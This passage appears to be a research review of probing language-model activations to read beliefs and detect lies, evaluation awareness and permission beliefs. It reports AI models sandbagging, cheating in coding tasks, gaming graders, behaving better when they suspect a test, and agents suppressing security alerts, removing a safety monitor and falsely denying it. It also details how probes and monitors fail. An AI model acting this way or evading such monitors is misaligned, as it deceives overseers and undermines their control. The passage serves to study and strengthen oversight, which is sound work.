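A building has many doors, so a monitor needs to know which one the robot represents as locked. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a method for decoding facts that link a property to a specific entity. They used texts that give the name, country, occupation and favourite food of two people, and recovered propositions such as "Alice lives in Laos" from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Llama 2.

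The method starts with four domain probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction for every value in its domain. To find the direction for Laos, for example, Feng and colleagues average the activations for texts that mention Laos, then subtract the average over all countries. At each token, the probe picks the country whose direction fits the activations best, or no country if none passes a threshold.

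These probes can detect Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, but not who lives where. For that, Feng and colleagues build on earlier evidence that the activations at a name or an attribute are roughly a sum of two parts:

$$Z = f(\text{word}) + g(k)$$

Here $f$ encodes the word and $g$ encodes which person, $k$, the word belongs to. "Alice" and "Laos" have different word parts but matching binding parts. The directions that hold the binding parts form the binding subspace, which the researchers find in three steps:

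1. They take a text about Alice in Laos and Bob in Peru, and move the binding parts of the two names to their midpoint. They do the same for the two countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so it gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5.
2. They add a small vector $x$ to Alice's activations and subtract it from Bob's, then add $y$ to those of Laos and subtract it from those of Peru. If $x$ and $y$ are matching binding directions, the right answer becomes more likely.
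3. They compute how strongly each pair of directions restores the answer, using the second derivative of the probability with respect to $x$ and $y$. They keep the 50 strongest of the 5,120 dimensions.

Feng and colleagues tested the subspace by interchange intervention. In texts about three people, they swapped the part of the activations in this subspace between two of the names, at every layer. If the subspace carries the binding, the model's answers should now place Alice in Bob's country and stay the same for the third person. Swapping the 50 dimensions was enough to produce this result, even when the swap involved the third person, although the subspace came from texts about two people. Swapping random subspaces did not produce it. A subspace found with distributed alignment search worked for the first two people but not for the second and third.

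The name probe finds the names, and the other probes find the countries, occupations and foods. A simple lookup then forms the propositions by pairing each country, occupation or food with the name whose activations are most similar to its own within the binding subspace.

Feng and colleagues fitted the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories, on Spanish translations, and in two situations that made the model answer wrongly. In one, an injected instruction told the model to always answer the opposite. In the other, they had fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts, a simple backdoor. The score is the number of propositions that the decoded and true sets share, divided by the number that appear in either set. With six facts per text, five right and one wrong would score 5/7, or 0.71.

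| Test texts | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, injected instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, injected instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, injected instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The injected instruction halved the model's answer score on templates and stories but barely affected the probes. A mismatch monitor relies on this difference. However, the probes recovered all six facts in only 55% of the ordinary stories, while asking the model recovered them in 93%. A monitor that compared every decoded fact with the model's answers would therefore raise false alarms on many texts where the model answered honestly.

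In a third test, the text stated the genders and occupations of two people, sometimes against stereotype. Both the model's answers and the probe were less accurate on texts that broke the stereotype, though the probe was much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model represents the text and how it answers questions about it. The result is also mild evidence that the probe reflects the model's representation, because a probe that only recovered the facts in the text would have no obvious reason to make more errors when those facts broke a stereotype.

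The method has so far worked in a very small setting, where each domain contains 14 to 60 values and the text states every fact. With three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. The robot's version would need to bind "locked" to the storeroom door and "unlocked" to the office door, and update those bindings as people used their keys.

### Stated and decoded beliefs in strategic games

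In games with hidden information, a model has to infer facts that its prompt doesn't state. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu had versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS play three kinds of these games. They used repeated two-choice games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide this from the others.

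Sobotka and colleagues compared two ways of finding out what a model believed about a hidden quantity, such as an opponent's card. They fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, and they asked the model directly. The probes were more accurate for four of the five quantities: the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by changing alone), the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The models' answers were more accurate for the fifth, the secret word, but there the researchers used a cruder decoding method that compared the activations with the model's own representation of each word.

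The models had no reason to lie about these things, so a gap between decoded belief and report doesn't show that a model intended to deceive, and a monitor that treated every mismatch as a lie would have flagged all of them.

The researchers then pushed the activations along the probes' directions, for example towards a stronger opposing card, and checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made when the opponent really held such a card. In the repeated games, this happened in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For GPT-OSS-20B in poker, the result was close to chance. Telling a model in the prompt what its probe had decoded changed its choices much more, but did not reliably improve its payoffs.

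### Did the model reach the conclusion, or did the probe?

Accurate probes may also have weak effects because the probe, rather than the model, estimates the hidden strategy. In the repeated games, this strategy is the opponent's probability of choosing each action, which anyone can estimate by counting past moves. The activations contain information about those moves, so a probe fitted to the true strategies of thousands of opponents could learn to do the counting even if the model never estimated the strategy. The models' stated beliefs did not have the same advantage, because the researchers did not train the models to answer these questions.

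This error produces the last case in the opening table. The robot may have registered the red light and the failed push without concluding anything about the lock. If the probe combines the two clues and decodes "locked", an honest robot that says "unlocked" will look deceptive to the monitor.

Sobotka and colleagues compared the probes with random guessing and with always giving the most common value. Neither baseline rules out this explanation, but several other controls would help:

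- Fit the same kind of probe to a simple summary of the prompt, such as the counts of past moves. If it does as well as the probe on activations, the activations have added nothing.
- Use the same labelled games to fit a correction to the model's stated beliefs. If this closes the gap, the model had the information but expressed it badly.
- Look at cases where the model is wrong. A probe that reads the model's belief should predict the model's mistaken moves better than the true state does.
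- Change the variable and check that both the action and the answer change in the right way.

The third and fourth controls are the most important for a monitor because they test the probe against the agent's behaviour as well as the truth. The 70% result on the fourth control is only weak support. It could mean that the models had the beliefs but made little use of them, or that the probes found directions the models didn't use.

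One can also decode beliefs without labels for the truth. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a false claim attached, such as that the capital of France is New York. They copied the activations from each layer and reasoning step into a separate run of the same model on a neutral prompt, which led the model to describe whatever the activations represented. They then counted how often "Paris" and "New York" came up. The more frequent answer tended to be the model's final answer, and strengthening one of the two candidates steered the answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

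This method never uses the right answer, so it can't learn to compute that answer. But it measures how prominent an idea is, and an idea can be prominent even when the model treats it as false. The method also works poorly when one candidate can't be described without the other, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues excluded such pairs. "Locked" and "unlocked" would probably be such a pair.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested probes for truth in general against the four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. In large models, the decoded values tracked the truth well and steering reliably changed behaviour, while coherence was moderate. These results make it more plausible that models have belief-like states, but each world-state variable still needs its own controls.

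### Asking the agent directly

Asking an agent what it believes takes less work than probing, because it needs no labelled training data. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study agents that overlook what they have just seen while doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. In a typical failure, an agent looking for a knife reads that there is one on a table, then reasons that it still has to find one.

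To measure what an agent believes at some moment, the researchers append a yes-or-no question to its history and compare the scores the model gives to the two answers. A model may lean towards "yes" on a question whatever has happened, so they subtract its leaning when the history is empty:

$$\beta = \big(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}\big)_{\text{with history}} - \big(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}\big)_{\text{without history}}$$

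Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for an answer, before conversion to a probability. Suppose the robot scores "yes, the door is locked" 0.7 above "no" with its history, and 1.2 above "no" without it. Then $\beta = 0.7 - 1.2 = -0.5$, so the robot's experience has made it less inclined to say that the door is locked, although it would still answer "yes".

Wang and colleagues applied this to 100 cases in which an agent had overlooked an observation. Before the action that led to the observation, the agents leaned neither way. After the action but before seeing its result, they leaned strongly towards a wrong answer. The observation moved them back only slightly, so they were still wrong when they chose their next action. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a description of the true state to the history, the agents' answers became correct and they completed more of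 the tasks.

Such oversights occurred in 77% of the failed runs of an agent fine-tuned on examples and 70% of those of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 7% of each agent's successful runs. They complicate checks that compare an agent's report with its log, because an agent that reports success after an error message appears in its history may have concealed the error or failed to take it in. Decoding the agent's beliefs could help distinguish these two cases.

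Asking an agent what it believes isn't enough to detect a mismatch, because an agent that misreports the state of the lock to its user may well give the same false answer to an appended question. Asking is mainly useful for finding honest mistakes, or as a second opinion when there is no reason to suspect deception.

Wang and colleagues' remedy for belief inertia would also give a monitor a report to check at every step, so the monitor wouldn't have to wait for the agent to mention the lock. The agent writes down what it expects an action to do, compares this with what it observes, and then updates a written summary of its situation. This method raised success rates on unfamiliar tasks by an average of 9.2 percentage points. In a test on one small model, it also reduced the total number of tokens per task, because the summary replaced the full history.

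### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when mismatches are rare. Suppose the robot takes 10,000 steps and really misreports on 20 of them. The monitor catches 90% of real mismatches and wrongly raises an alarm on 2% of the other steps (the numbers are invented). It then raises 18 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real:

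$$\frac{0.9 \times 20}{0.9 \times 20 + 0.02 \times 9{,}980} = \frac{18}{217.6} \approx 8\%$$

A second check on each alarm greatly increases the share that are true. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 16 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, so about 62% of the remaining alarms are true. Together, the two checks miss about four of the 20 misreports.

The calculation assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. A second probe fitted on the same rooms would probably misread many of the same steps. If it confirmed half of the false alarms, only about 14% of the remaining alarms would be real. The robot's next action would be a better check. If the robot says the door is unlocked and then goes to fetch the key, its action supports the decoded belief over the report. A log of the robot's commands or a recording from another camera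 could also help.

Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to detect false claims in agents' reports. Each probe scored every word of a run, and the highest score became the score for the whole run. The table applies the probes' published detection rates to the same 10,000 steps with 20 real cases.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
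|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 11 | 200 | 5% |
| 5% | 100% | 20 | 499 | 4% |

This is only a rough guide, because the detection rates are for whole runs and were measured on just 37 deceptive runs, while the false-positive rates are for single turns. Runs in the benchmark lasted 16 turns on average, so a false-positive rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of honest runs if errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues also replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations. Their probe therefore detects signs of deception in the second model's processing of the transcript, and can't reveal what the agent itself believed.

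Small errors in setting the threshold can also inflate a probe's reported detection rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined a well-known deception probe in *Did you lie?*. The probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. After they corrected how the released code set the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

### Forgetting, confusion and role-play

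Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and they require that the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement. A mismatch between what a model believes and what it reports can also have causes other than lying.

The robot may report something false because it has forgotten what it observed. Suppose it pushes the storeroom door at step 10, finds it locked, and writes at step 200 that the storeroom is open. Comparing the report with the belief from step 10 would make forgetting look like lying, so the monitor has to read the variable again at step 200. In the strategic games, probes quickly learned to decode the opponent's first and most recent moves from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, but took longer with moves from the middle of the game. If the reading at step 200 is unclear, the overseer could remind a copy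 of the robot about the failed push and ask for the report again. A robot that had forgotten should correct the report, but a deceptive one might too once caught, so a correction wouldn't prove honesty. Repeating the false report would be evidence against forgetting.

A mismatch can also come from confusion. The robot may believe that the storeroom is locked and the office is open, but misread which door the question is about. Decoding propositions helps because it shows which value belongs to which door. The overseer can also rephrase the question. If the report changes with the wording while the decoded belief stays the same, the robot more likely misunderstood the question than lied.

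Role-play may be the hardest cause to separate from lying, because the model can represent several points of view at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which two small models read stories about a character who misses an event, such as someone moving a piece of chocolate. Linear probes could decode both what the character believed and what the reader knew, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' answers about beliefs. The character's belief was less stable than the reader's, and changed with details of the wording that should not have mattered. If the robot's model is playing the night watchman, a monitor might likewise decode two beliefs about the lock, and would need to know which one governs the robot's actions.

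### What deception probes detect

Many researchers try to detect lying directly, with probes trained to separate honest statements from deceptive ones. Such a probe relies on a signal that accompanies lies in general, so it doesn't need a list of facts or a world-state variable for each one.

Probes detect lies well when a prompt tells the model to deceive. Their performance is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, where 0.5 is chance. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on varied writing styles reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. *Rift* (2026) used a bluffing game in which the model had to invent its own lie. A measure computed from the activations separated every lie from the truthful answer, even when the prompt told the model to make the lie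 sound natural. But in both papers the model was instructed to deceive, so a probe might be detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models that had learned to lie in training. They first had to make sure that the models believed the opposite of what they said, since a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief about the sky. One of their 13 trained models believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about the user into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly, even though it writes in its reasoning that it knows. The translation is evidence of what the model believes, just as an action is evidence of what the robot believes.

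The three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had median accuracies of 81% to 85% on prompted lies, with lies and honest answers weighted equally. On the trained models, their median accuracies fell to between 50% and 65%, where chance is 50%. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may help as one tool among several.

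These failures happen partly because a probe can learn something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, and collected 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its usual assistant role, because users see the same falsehood either way. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the characters' false answers, especially when the true answers appeared under the same character prompt.

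Three further tests were designed to find the cause. In one, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it, so a probe that tracked obedience would score the wrong answer higher. In another, the character privately held a false belief. In the third, earlier examples made false answers more likely than true ones. Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers conflicting with an instruction, passed all three.

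*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also traces probe failures to the probes' training data. Truth probes fitted only on contexts where the model answered honestly had an AUROC near zero in some tests of deception, meaning they consistently ranked false answers as truer. Probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 at the same layer, even on a model trained with rewards to answer falsely. The activations contained the information about truth, but the first probes had learned to detect something else.

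A probe trained on mixed data may not detect every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. Probes matched to a particular kind of deception often outperformed a general one.

A world-state variable avoids part of this difficulty, because it only has to represent the lock, and the monitor finds the lie by comparing that variable with the robot's report. But it can pick up the same false associations, because in ordinary training rooms the robot's report and its instructions nearly always agree with its belief, and a probe could track any of the three. Besides the rooms with a misleading light, researchers would need rooms where the robot has orders to report the opposite of what it believes, earns a reward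 for a false report, or speaks as the night watchman. In each, the decoded belief should agree with the robot's choice between the key and the door.

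## Reading whether an agent thinks it is being tested, watched or permitted to act

A robot's belief about a lock affects where it drives, but its beliefs about its own situation could affect everything it does, including how honestly it reports. The four that matter most for safety are whether it is being tested, whether anyone is watching, whether an action is allowed, and whether the action's effects are real. If an agent behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, inspections will not show how it acts the rest of the time.

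Researchers have mostly studied agents' belief that they are being tested, called evaluation awareness. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that researchers may underestimate how consistently models recognise tests and how well models understand the ways people monitor them.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) appends closed questions to a conversation and scores the conversation by the share of answers that classify it as an evaluation. Of its 20 questions, 17 are direct and three are about signs such as whether the exchange feels spontaneous. But Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that a question about testing may itself make a model suspect a test. Reading the model's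 activations avoids giving it that hint.

### Why these beliefs are harder to label than a wall

A program can label every connection in a maze because the text specifies where the walls are, but the text of a prompt doesn't determine whether it is a test. An evaluator and a customer could send an agent exactly the same request. The label would record which of them sent it, but the agent can't see the sender and could only judge how likely each one is.

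Researchers therefore get their labels from scenarios they design, and every contrast brings other differences with it.

| Belief | Contrast that supplies the label | What else tends to differ |
|---|---|---|
| This is a test | benchmark questions, or messages from real users | format, length and tone |
| Someone is watching | a prompt that mentions a reviewer, or one that doesn't | the hint that care is expected |
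| This action is allowed | an instruction that permits the action, or one that forbids it | what the agent is about to do |
| The effects are real | "this is a real situation", or "imagine that" | how serious the request sounds |

A probe can learn the third column instead of the first. The same could happen with the robot's red light, but researchers could separate the light from the lock by leaving the light on above an unlocked door. It is much harder to write a test that resembles real use in every respect, or to find real requests that look exactly like tests.

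### Probes that separate tests from real use

Nguyen and colleagues built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their best general-purpose probe from questions such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation, with each question answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations at the answer and used the difference between the "yes" and "no" averages as the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they averaged how far each token's activations lay along that direction.

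The probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on a separate set of questions, each labelled as a test or as real use. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and random directions 0.517, so neither prompt length nor special characters alone can explain the probe's result. The probe's score is probably a little too high, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best of 80 layers.

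They then applied the probe to four datasets that researchers use to study deception. It classified all the prompts in one about insider trading as tests, along with 94% in one about deliberate underperformance, 81% in one about role-play, and 37% in one whose short entries resemble real situations. If the model also takes those prompts to be tests, the first three datasets mostly show how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

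But the probe also classified some real users' messages as tests, especially maths problems that looked like benchmark items. Either the model had mistaken them for tests, or the probe was detecting their format.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two explanations by crossing format with context. Its data include ordinary benchmark questions, ordinary user messages, user messages that a language model rewrote in benchmark format, and opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which stand in for casually worded tests. A probe that detects context should group the rewritten messages with the ordinary user messages, while a probe that detects format should group them with the benchmark questions. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite this work as finding that standard probes mainly track format. Probes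 trained on pairs that separate format from context did recover a signal for context.

Nayan and colleagues used the same data to ask models directly whether each conversation was a test. Of 32 open-weight models, the best had an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary conversations to 0.508, which is close to chance. Some models correctly identified over 90% of the tests in benchmark format but almost none of the real requests in that format.

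This result complicates the criticism of probes. If a model treats benchmark format as proof of a test, a probe that follows the format correctly reads the model's belief, even when that belief is wrong. Monitoring depends on whether the model behaves differently on the prompts that the probe classifies as tests, and finding that out requires an intervention.

### Steering the belief

Nguyen and colleagues gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It normally answered 58.6% correctly, but only 15.6% when a prompt told it to underperform. They pushed its activations towards "deployment", which should restore some of the lost accuracy if the model's belief that it was being tested kept its score low.

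| Change | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| Push along the probe's direction | under 5% |
| Push along a sparse-autoencoder feature for Japanese emoticons | about 22% |
| Push along the best of 15 sparse-autoencoder features | 25% |
| Extra line in the prompt about deployment | 83% |

The probe's direction failed the test. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't use this representation when it underperforms on these questions. That seems plausible, since the prompt had ordered it to do badly, giving it a reason to underperform whether or not it was being tested. The extra line worked, but it may have acted as a new instruction. The emoticon feature did almost as well as the best feature, so a modest recovery from steering is weak evidence that the model's beliefs changed.

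Also in 2025, Hua and colleagues worked on steering models to act as if they were deployed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, rebuilt their probe from the same 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The direction is the average difference at the last token:

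$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(h_i^{\text{user}} - h_i^{\text{evaluator}}\big)$$

The two halves of a pair differ in little besides the stated situation, so style is less of a problem in the data used to fit the probe. It is a problem again in the test data, because Heidari and colleagues used real conversations and items from an honesty benchmark, which also differ in style. In all six models, at least one layer separated the conversations from the benchmark items with an AUROC above 0.7. At several other layers, the AUROC was below chance.

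They next had each model answer 1,000 of the benchmark's prompts three times, while another language model judged whether the answers showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The probe's readings barely predicted which prompts would lead to answers that did show awareness. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction predicted them just as well.

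A monitor could not count this as a mismatch, because the models' outputs contained no claim about testing. Prompting the models for one would bring back the hint that Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models. Steering towards the evaluator side raised the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale, depending on the model, though strong steering sometimes led to empty answers. The direction can therefore cause a model to talk about being tested. But it comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so steering may only activate the concept of an evaluator. The experiment didn't measure whether the models became more honest or more careful.

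In the Olmo models, the direction hardly changed after the first stage of post-training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the later versions, so a probe fitted on one of these versions would probably still work on the next.

Nayan and colleagues come closer to a causal test of behaviour. In small Gemma models, pushing along such directions at several layers changed the results on three other tasks, while random pushes did not. The directions therefore have a specific effect, but it could come from something other than a belief about testing.

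### Belief or general caution?

General caution is the most likely alternative explanation. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different statements attached. Adding that the situation was real lowered the average compliance rate from 18.0% to 12.2%, and adding that a grader would assess the answer lowered it to 13.2%. The two statements imply opposite things about whether this is a test, yet both made the models more careful. A direction for caution could therefore be mistaken for a variable for "this is a test" or for "this is real", depending on which one the researchers were looking for.

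A belief that the consequences aren't real may have the opposite effect. Nayan and colleagues wrote 2,587 pairs of prompts for a version of DeepSeek-R1, each presenting the same task as either real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was presented as hypothetical, but ambiguous answers mostly replaced them, and compliance hardly rose.

To separate belief from caution, researchers need situations in which the two lead to different actions, as they did to tell a belief about the lock from a plan to fetch the key. Suppose the robot can risk breaking a jammed door by forcing it, or take a slow detour. If it believes the building is a simulation, it should be more willing to force the door, since nothing real would break. If it also believes an examiner is scoring how well it follows its route, it should follow the route more strictly. A variable for general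 caution would make it more careful with both the door and the route. Swapping the variable in both situations would show whether it represents belief or caution.

Steering vectors often have side effects of this kind. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that the vectors consistently change how often jailbreak attempts succeed. A steering result on a safety test should therefore come with results for unrelated vectors applied at the same strength.

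### What developers have found in their own models

Developers can run these experiments on their strongest models, and Anthropic has published several. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This is evidence that the model represents the distinction, but only weak evidence that the distinction guides its behaviour.

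The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers both measuring evaluation awareness that the model doesn't voice and inhibiting the model's internal representations of it. For one of its Mythos models, Anthropic found that suppressing these representations increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models. This could be because the model behaves better when it believes someone is testing it, or because the suppression made it less careful in general.

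A replication gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. According to the news site gentic.news, a team at AISI repeated Anthropic's method and also built steering vectors from pairs of sentences whose difference in meaning was neutral. These vectors could also push behaviour in opposite directions, and the effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength. One vector reduced the model's remarks about being tested and, when the model made no such remarks, also reduced its misaligned actions. If the vector had only weakened a belief about testing that restrained the model, misaligned actions should not have fallen, so it evidently changed something else too. The site is a secondary source, but comparison with neutral vectors is the right control.

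A related belief concerns the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarises Anthropic's results on two models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish environments that were easier to cheat from those that were harder. Steering against the grader representation changed Fable 5's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

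The Fable 5 result is causal, and it suggests that the model used some of the information in the representation. But reward would also fall if the push made the model worse at its tasks. It would be much better evidence of a belief if the model lost only the reward it gained by pleasing the grader and did the rest of its work as well as before.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, say more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspect they are being tested. According to the article, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

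Anthropic also looked for awareness of being tested that Mythos 5.2 did not voice. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings link the model's belief that it is being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

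cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes what the model does, in direction or in size. The objection is a strong one, because the connection to a choice is the judge's interpretation. The model might have made the same choice if it had believed the situation was real, and only changing the belief would show whether it would.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in a coding environment where Fable 5.2 often cheats. A line added to the prompt, describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line cut it only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have taken the line as a sign that it was in a test, or only that its behaviour mattered. Either way, it may look more honest than it is when it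 recognises a test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its written thoughts about how someone will grade or reward it. This measure misses any belief that the model doesn't write down. The card lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment evidence.

### Training in a belief that researchers know

None of these studies has an independent record of what the model believes. Højmark and colleagues offer a way to create one by training the belief into the model.

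They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please the grader at the expense of users and developers. When the grader rewards what people want, the two aims lead to the same behaviour. To separate them, the researchers created conflicting beliefs:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty.
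2. A language model turned the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals.
3. They trained a copy of the model on these documents.
4. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.
5. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The documents describe what each party rewards but never how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Although stating the preference in a prompt would have been easier, a model might not believe it or might recognise the statement as a test.

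Setting two parties against each other addresses a problem the researchers call belief transfer. In early trials, the documents described one party at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law prefers a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style, so its behaviour changed as intended, but because of a belief about the leadership.

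The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one coding task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
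| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version therefore acts on its beliefs about the grader far more than the earlier one does. For preferences about coding style, Højmark and colleagues compare rates on a log-odds scale, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. On that scale, the differences in the table are about 0.7 and 4.2.

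The early version also shows why a comparison needs two copies. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the original rate, probably because they all discuss honesty and so made honesty more prominent. With a single copy, this drop would have looked like the effect of a belief about the grader. Comparing two copies removes most of the drop because it occurs in both.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party (the grader, users or the leadership). On short coding tasks, it identified the right party each time.

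The measure uses behaviour alone, but the same copies could test a probe. One could fit a variable for "the grader rewards completion" and read it in both copies on the same prompt. The readings should be opposite, and they should differ more when training has instilled the belief more strongly. Prompt style can't explain the difference, because the prompts are identical. The same test could work for evaluation awareness if one copy were taught that a certain company name appears only in tests and the other that it appears only in real work. Højmark and colleagues expect their approach to help with other properties that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure.

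The ground truth would still be imperfect. In some environments, the trained models seldom recalled the new facts, so a missing signal might mean the belief wasn't active then. Training also changes the model's weights, so a probe fitted on the original model may not work on the trained copies. Earlier work found that beliefs implanted this way have internal representations close to those of real facts, which gives some reason to expect the probe to work. Models also sometimes saw through the setup. In one transcript, the model sided with users because it thought graders would reward this.

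### What a reading of "I am permitted" could settle

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents considered whether to preserve safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts after deciding that an instruction not to send Slack messages also covered them. On October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, and later wrongly denied having done so.

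OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation, but it raises "benign" over-persistence as one possibility, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). It also wants to know whether its models tend to evade monitoring in particular. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the company plans to use paired evaluations, resample how agents continue from the same point, and probe their activations.

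If OpenAI had been able to read a causally validated variable for "I am permitted to do this" just before each agent acted, it could have compared the reading with the agent's written reason. If an agent wrote that its instructions covered the action while the variable showed "not permitted", the written reason would probably not be the real one. A reading of "permitted" would mean that the agent was at least not knowingly breaking a rule at that moment.

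A reading of "permitted" would not show why the agent believed it was allowed to act. It might have misread the instruction, or training might have inclined it to find readings that let it proceed, much as a person who badly wants to finish a job can sincerely conclude that a rule doesn't apply. Knowing when the belief changed would help identify the cause. The first agent initially judged that the instruction did not cover safety alerts, then reversed its view. If the variable had switched to "permitted" before the agent wrote any argument for the change, the argument would look like a justification added later. If it had switched only afterwards, the reasoning may have produced the belief, or the probe may have picked up the agent's written conclusion from the text.

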